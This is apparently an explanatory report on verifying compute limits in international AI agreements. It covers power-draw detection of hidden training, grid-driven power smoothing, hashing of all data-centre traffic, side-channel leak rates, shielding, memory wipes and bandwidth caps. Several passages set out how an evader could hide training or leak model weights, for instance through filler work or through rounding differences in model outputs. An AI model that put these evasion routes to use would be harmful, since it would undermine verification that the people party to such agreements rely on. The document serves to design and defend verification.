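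Real data centres may produce similar patterns. Servers that only read users' prompts can repeat the same calculation in step, as can servers running a large batch of tests on a finished model. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues also found a beat of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second from the chip's own power controller. Gravitational-wave researchers catalogue such false signals, and a monitor could do the same for each site, but real training would then be easier to miss at the catalogued frequencies.

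A site may also be allowed to train small models, and the beat doesn't reveal how large a run is. Total electricity use doesn't help much either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that an A100's energy use alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of its declared capacity, although the strictest extra checks reduce this figure to 5.9%.

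The owner's declarations can make training easier to recognise. In November 2026 Kimpson went back to a probe on a single H200 and tested whether the chip was running the work its owner had declared, instead of whether it was training. The detector learns only from recordings of the declared work and flags anything that looks different, so the monitor doesn't need to predict how training might be disguised. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within a day of declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

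If the monitor forgets to record one kind of declared work, the detector raises an alarm whenever the chip does that work, which is harmless because everyone notices. It is more dangerous for the recordings to include training, because the detector can then treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the detector with work they know to be training. They also need recordings from several days, because a detector based on a few minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

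The test used one small model on one chip. The disguises did not adapt to the detector and did not include Gargiulo and Kulp's disguise D. A company that serves many models would have to declare and record far more kinds of work.

### Batteries and power smoothing

The power swings that reveal training also endanger the electricity grid, because generators can't follow a load that jumps by tens of megawatts in a fraction of a second. *NERC's level 3 alert puts data centres on notice* (Bonner, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid's reliability, issued an urgent warning about massive power fluctuations from AI data centres. NERC is also preparing the way for mandatory rules, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. In November 2026, NERC and the regional grid operator PJM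 each sent proposals to federal regulators, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

Honest operators therefore have a growing reason to flatten their power draw. Choukse and colleagues compare software that gives idle chips filler work, a chip setting that keeps power above a minimum, and batteries. The table also shows where a monitor might still detect the regular power swings of training.

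| Method | Reported cost | Where the beat might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Battery for the whole site | Equipment, wear and some lost energy | Between the battery and the chips, or in the battery's own charging |
| Battery in each rack | The same, spread over many racks | Inside the rack |
| Minimum power level on the chip | 10.5% more energy in one simulation | At the site's meter, but weaker |
| Filler work | Under 3% of performance at one large cluster | Possibly only in detailed measurements of each chip |

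A battery for the whole site is the easiest for a monitor to handle, because the monitor can put a second meter between the battery and the chips. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training, so a meter on the battery would also work. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for energy storage, and Jensen and colleagues designed their prototype for racks. If the storage is in the racks, the monitor would need a meter inside every one, which requires much more intrusive access.

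Filler work is a bigger problem. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), written by engineers at the company that runs the cluster, reports that filler software "completely mitigated" the pulses of a training run and reduced performance by less than 3%. If it also hides the beat from the tracker, an evader would need only to accept that small loss of performance and use some extra electricity, instead of doing 93% more computing. Kimpson and colleagues' conclusion that hiding takes much more computing would then no longer hold for site meters.

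Nobody has published a test of the tracker on a smoothed site. An algorithm that follows the beat for hours may still detect it when it is too faint to see in a chart. In the simulations, equipment that removed half of the swing near the beat's frequency lowered detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more in the middle of the range cut detection to between 45% and 63%. One of the eight simulated disguises raised power during the pauses, much as filler work does, and the tracker caught every recording. Moderate smoothing therefore seems tolerable, but thorough smoothing would probably make the method much less effective.

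A monitor can't treat smoothing as evidence of guilt when grid operators demand it. An agreement could still require owners to declare the equipment and software they use for smoothing, and to allow meters on the chips' side of any battery. Inspectors could also ask why a site that declares only inference needs to suppress regular power swings that come mainly from training. Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe to look for the parameter update within a single chip. This method doesn't depend on thousands of chips pausing together, so it might work at a smoothed site, but they did not test it on a chip that was running filler work.

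## Recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre

Electrical sensors and chip readings can both fail if an evader disguises the work well enough. Another approach tries to make hidden work useless by stopping its results from leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for data centres with 100,000 chips or more. Devices on every cable record a fingerprint of all traffic, and the monitor later checks samples of the traffic to see whether the declared work produces them. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes the same kind of check.

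### From the cable to the checking facility

The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a public formula calculates from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash. An owner who has handed over a hash therefore can't later pass off different data as the original.

The taps sit on the cables that connect the cluster to the outside world, just behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Guards or cameras are needed to ensure that no other connection exists.

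Traffic then passes through a "Secure Gateway Device". A sender can encode information in the timing of network messages and in the fields it can fill freely, so the gateway releases messages on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers. It also hashes the messages' contents, and only the hashes go to the monitor.

Rival states would not trust the same chip to do this, so each side supplies some of the equipment and watches the other's through optical splitters, which are simple parts that copy a light signal and contain no software. The owner gets a copy of everything that goes to the monitor and can confirm it contains only correct hashes. The two sides also generate the random numbers together. Each commits to a number before it sees the other's, so neither can choose the result.

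Later, the monitor picks some of the hashes and asks the owner to account for them. The owner has to store its prompts and answers, and it sends the matching ones to a separate checking facility. Computers there run the declared model on the same prompts, rebuild the original traffic and hash it. If the hashes match, the declared work could have produced that traffic. The monitor learns the outcome without seeing the data.

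Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of this facility to others. For example, each side could bring its own computers, run the same check and compare the results.

The monitor needs to check only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false, a monitor who checks 3,200 records at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is. An evader who falsifies only one record in 100,000 has a 97% chance of escaping the same checks. But if the monitor repeats the checks every day, the chance of catching this evader reaches 94% after 90 days.

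Hashes also need to protect the owner's secrets. Nobody can calculate the data from a hash, but a monitor could guess the data and check whether the guess produces the same hash. If each hash covered a single token of a chatbot's answer, the monitor could try all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could work out a plausible sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or one hash for many messages.

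### What remains for an evader

The gateway doesn't detect hidden work. Chips that answer users often leave much of their arithmetic capacity idle, and an owner could use it to train a model in secret. The owner would then have to get the results past the taps.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that a small leak is tolerable. Suppose an evader can secretly send 5,000 bits a second and wants to extract a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each:

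70 × 10^9 bytes × 8 = 5.6 × 10^11 bits

5.6 × 10^11 bits / 5,000 bits per second = 1.12 × 10^8 seconds, or about 3.5 years

By then the model would be badly out of date. The leak would also be far too slow to link hidden training at several sites in the usual way.

The argument is much weaker for small results. At 5,000 bits a second, a 100 MB update to an existing model would take about two days, and 100 kB of research notes would take under three minutes. The evader could also keep the hidden model inside the data centre and send out only its answers, at up to about 300 tokens a second. That is too slow for a commercial service but could be valuable to a small research team.

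A much larger leak may run through the declared model's answers. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, so a rerun sometimes produces a slightly different answer. If the checking facility tolerates such differences, an evader can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leak can carry about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to 40 million bits a second.

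| Type of leak | Estimated rate | Time to send the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of the declared model | 40 million bits a second | 4 hours |
| Physical leaks that bypass the taps | 5,000 bits a second | 3.5 years |
| Pretended hardware failures | About 1,250 bits a day | Over a million years |

The leak rate through the model's answers is a worst case, with every chip working at full capacity and the evader controlling all the outputs. It is still 8,000 times the physical leak rate that MIRI would tolerate, so sealing the building achieves little until the checking facility can reproduce answers almost exactly.

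### Why a secret evader is easier to stop

An evader under an agreement wants the other side to keep restraining itself, so being caught once can defeat the evader's purpose. Cryptographers call this kind of opponent a covert adversary. In ordinary computer security, by contrast, an attacker can keep trying until it succeeds once.

An open attacker with a 10% chance of breaking into a system each month has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in a year (1 − 0.9^12). A monitor with a 10% chance of noticing a secret evader each month has the same 72% chance of catching it within the year. The monitor can therefore combine several cheap, imperfect defences and keep the sensitivity of its sensors secret, so that the evader does not know what is safe.

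This advantage has limits. A state can practise on a copy of the monitoring equipment and use only the methods that evade it. A mismatched hash may also come from a hardware fault. Excusing every mismatch would let an evader pass off cheating as a fault, but treating every mismatch as cheating would soon end the agreement. The two sides would need to settle in advance how to investigate mismatches.

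The argument also holds only if the evader still cares about being discovered. A government that has decided to leave the agreement can expel the inspectors and keep its hidden results.

### Sealing the building

MIRI would reduce physical leaks with metal enclosures around groups of racks, filters on power cables, sensors, and noise that the monitor generates. The Shannon–Hartley theorem explains why noise helps:

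C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

The most information a channel can carry per second depends on the range of frequencies it uses and the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To limit a channel with a range of 1 GHz to 1,000 bits a second, the monitor has to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Enclosures weaken the signal, noise generators raise the noise, and the evader has to transmit at low power to avoid detection by sensors.

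Inspectors would also take apart randomly chosen racks to look for hidden transmitters. If 10% of racks contained one and inspectors never missed one, opening ten racks would give a 65% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 10%. Opening ten racks at $4 million each would put $40 million of hardware out of use, at least temporarily, so inspections work better as a deterrent than as a search.

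MIRI's estimates come from a three-week study, and nobody has tested the defences as a complete system. MIRI is unsure whether a thorough teardown would find equipment that an evader hid during manufacturing.

### Wiping the memory

A hidden training run has to store its partly trained model somewhere. Periodic memory wipes would destroy it, but the monitor must be able to confirm that the owner erased everything.

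*Memory Wipes*, by Amodo Design, an engineering company that works on AI verification, describes a way to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped. The monitor sends the machine a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough values to fill its memory. The monitor then asks for the values at random locations, and the machine has about a millisecond to return each one.

A machine that had kept other data in some of the space would have to recalculate the missing values. Each one takes at least 65,536 steps to recalculate, more than the roughly 40,900 that the processor in the test could perform in a millisecond. The owner has to wipe all connected machines at once, or the data could move from one to another.

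An evader leaking 5,000 bits a second could save only 54 MB between daily wipes, while the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB.

Amodo Design scaled up results from its own hardware and estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. A daily wipe would therefore take up about 3% of computing time. Wiping 15 TB of disk storage as well could take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed after about the first 12 GB. Daily wipes would be impossible with disks that slow, so data centres might have to move storage out of the monitored machines. The wipe also can't reach some memory, such as the space that holds the wiping program itself, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches.

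The table brings together what the main layers would cost an operator.

| Layer | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Storing a year of traffic from 100,000 chips | Up to €22.5 million in hard drives |
| Gateway | Messages arrive 10 to 100 milliseconds later |
| Enclosures, filters and noise generators | $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, or 0.1–0.5% of their price |
| Opening ten racks | About $40 million of hardware out of use |
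| Wiping memory without disks | 43 minutes for each wipe |

The storage figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every token travels in its own message with about 200 bytes of overhead. Even so, it is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Guards would add to the total, and MIRI expects guarding and inspections to cost more than the enclosures.

### How much data to let in

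Evaders have to get hidden results out of the data centre, but the amount of data coming in matters too. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a simpler tool that limits how much data machines exchange, regardless of content. Training sent 2 to 3 GB a second between two machines with two A100 chips each, while answering text prompts averaged about 10 kB.

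A limit of 1 MB a second therefore separated the two easily. A low-communication form of distributed training also exceeded the limit, because it cut total traffic about a hundredfold but still sent bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second. Image generation came closer to the limit, with peaks of about 700 kB a second.

But loading the model at the start exceeded the limit. At 1 MB a second, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take more than 11 days to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the monitor could make an exception for models that its own server has checked. Their software also ran on the owner's machines, so a dishonest owner could have falsified the readings.

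*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that restricting communication might barely slow reinforcement learning. A developer could generate practice attempts on 95% of its computing power, all of it under verification, and train the model on them using a hidden 5%. The fingerprints would reveal nothing wrong, because the declared model did produce the attempts.

The developer would then need to bring the improved model back in. A list of approved models would stop the developer from bringing it in openly, but Cankaya and colleagues put no limit on information hidden in incoming data. Users' prompts, images and files can contain almost anything, and a device that rewrote them might make the service worse. AI agents that watch video or computer screens need far more incoming data than chatbots do, so a tight limit would hurt them most. Limits on outgoing data are easier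 to accept, and Anthropic already uses them to protect its models from theft.

### Whether checks can keep up with real workloads

Sampling keeps the number of checks small, but each check has to reproduce the original calculation. This now looks feasible. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that gives identical results on every run, reportedly with little loss of speed. The owner would also have to record which requests the chips processed together and which software versions they used.

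The design fits data centres that serve customers better than those that do research. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimates on chatbot traffic, but developers also use many chips for experiments. A tap at the edge of the building records only the inputs and outputs of these experiments, so checking one may require rerunning a long job. Taps on the links between machines would give more detail, but in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya expects devices that clean traffic to disrupt those faster links more than the links at the building's edge.

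*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes instead that an owner prove all its work splits into small, separate jobs, without revealing what they are. Inference naturally splits this way. A long prompt may take up a couple of megabytes, while each step of a large training run depends on a half-trained model of several terabytes. According to the paper, no frontier training run could pass, even with an algorithm designed to cheat. The proof would not rule out smaller runs.

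### What exists so far

Much of the hardware is already on sale. Stock exchanges use taps to record trades, and Cankaya reports that such devices can handle 800 gigabits a second. Ulyssean and Amodo Design have built prototype taps for AI verification, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* explores how to design a device that hashes the traffic.

The complete system remains a proposal. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of the gateway in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of a typical data centre link. Other researchers have built faster devices that clean traffic, but those require one party to trust the device.

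According to a progress report by Amodo Design, summarised in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the underlying algorithms had advanced significantly, but the security of the checking servers, the installation of taps and physical audits were all "not on track". Work on defeating the recomputation checks had not begun. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a first demonstration within a few months, using one server to answer prompts, a gateway and a second server to check the results.
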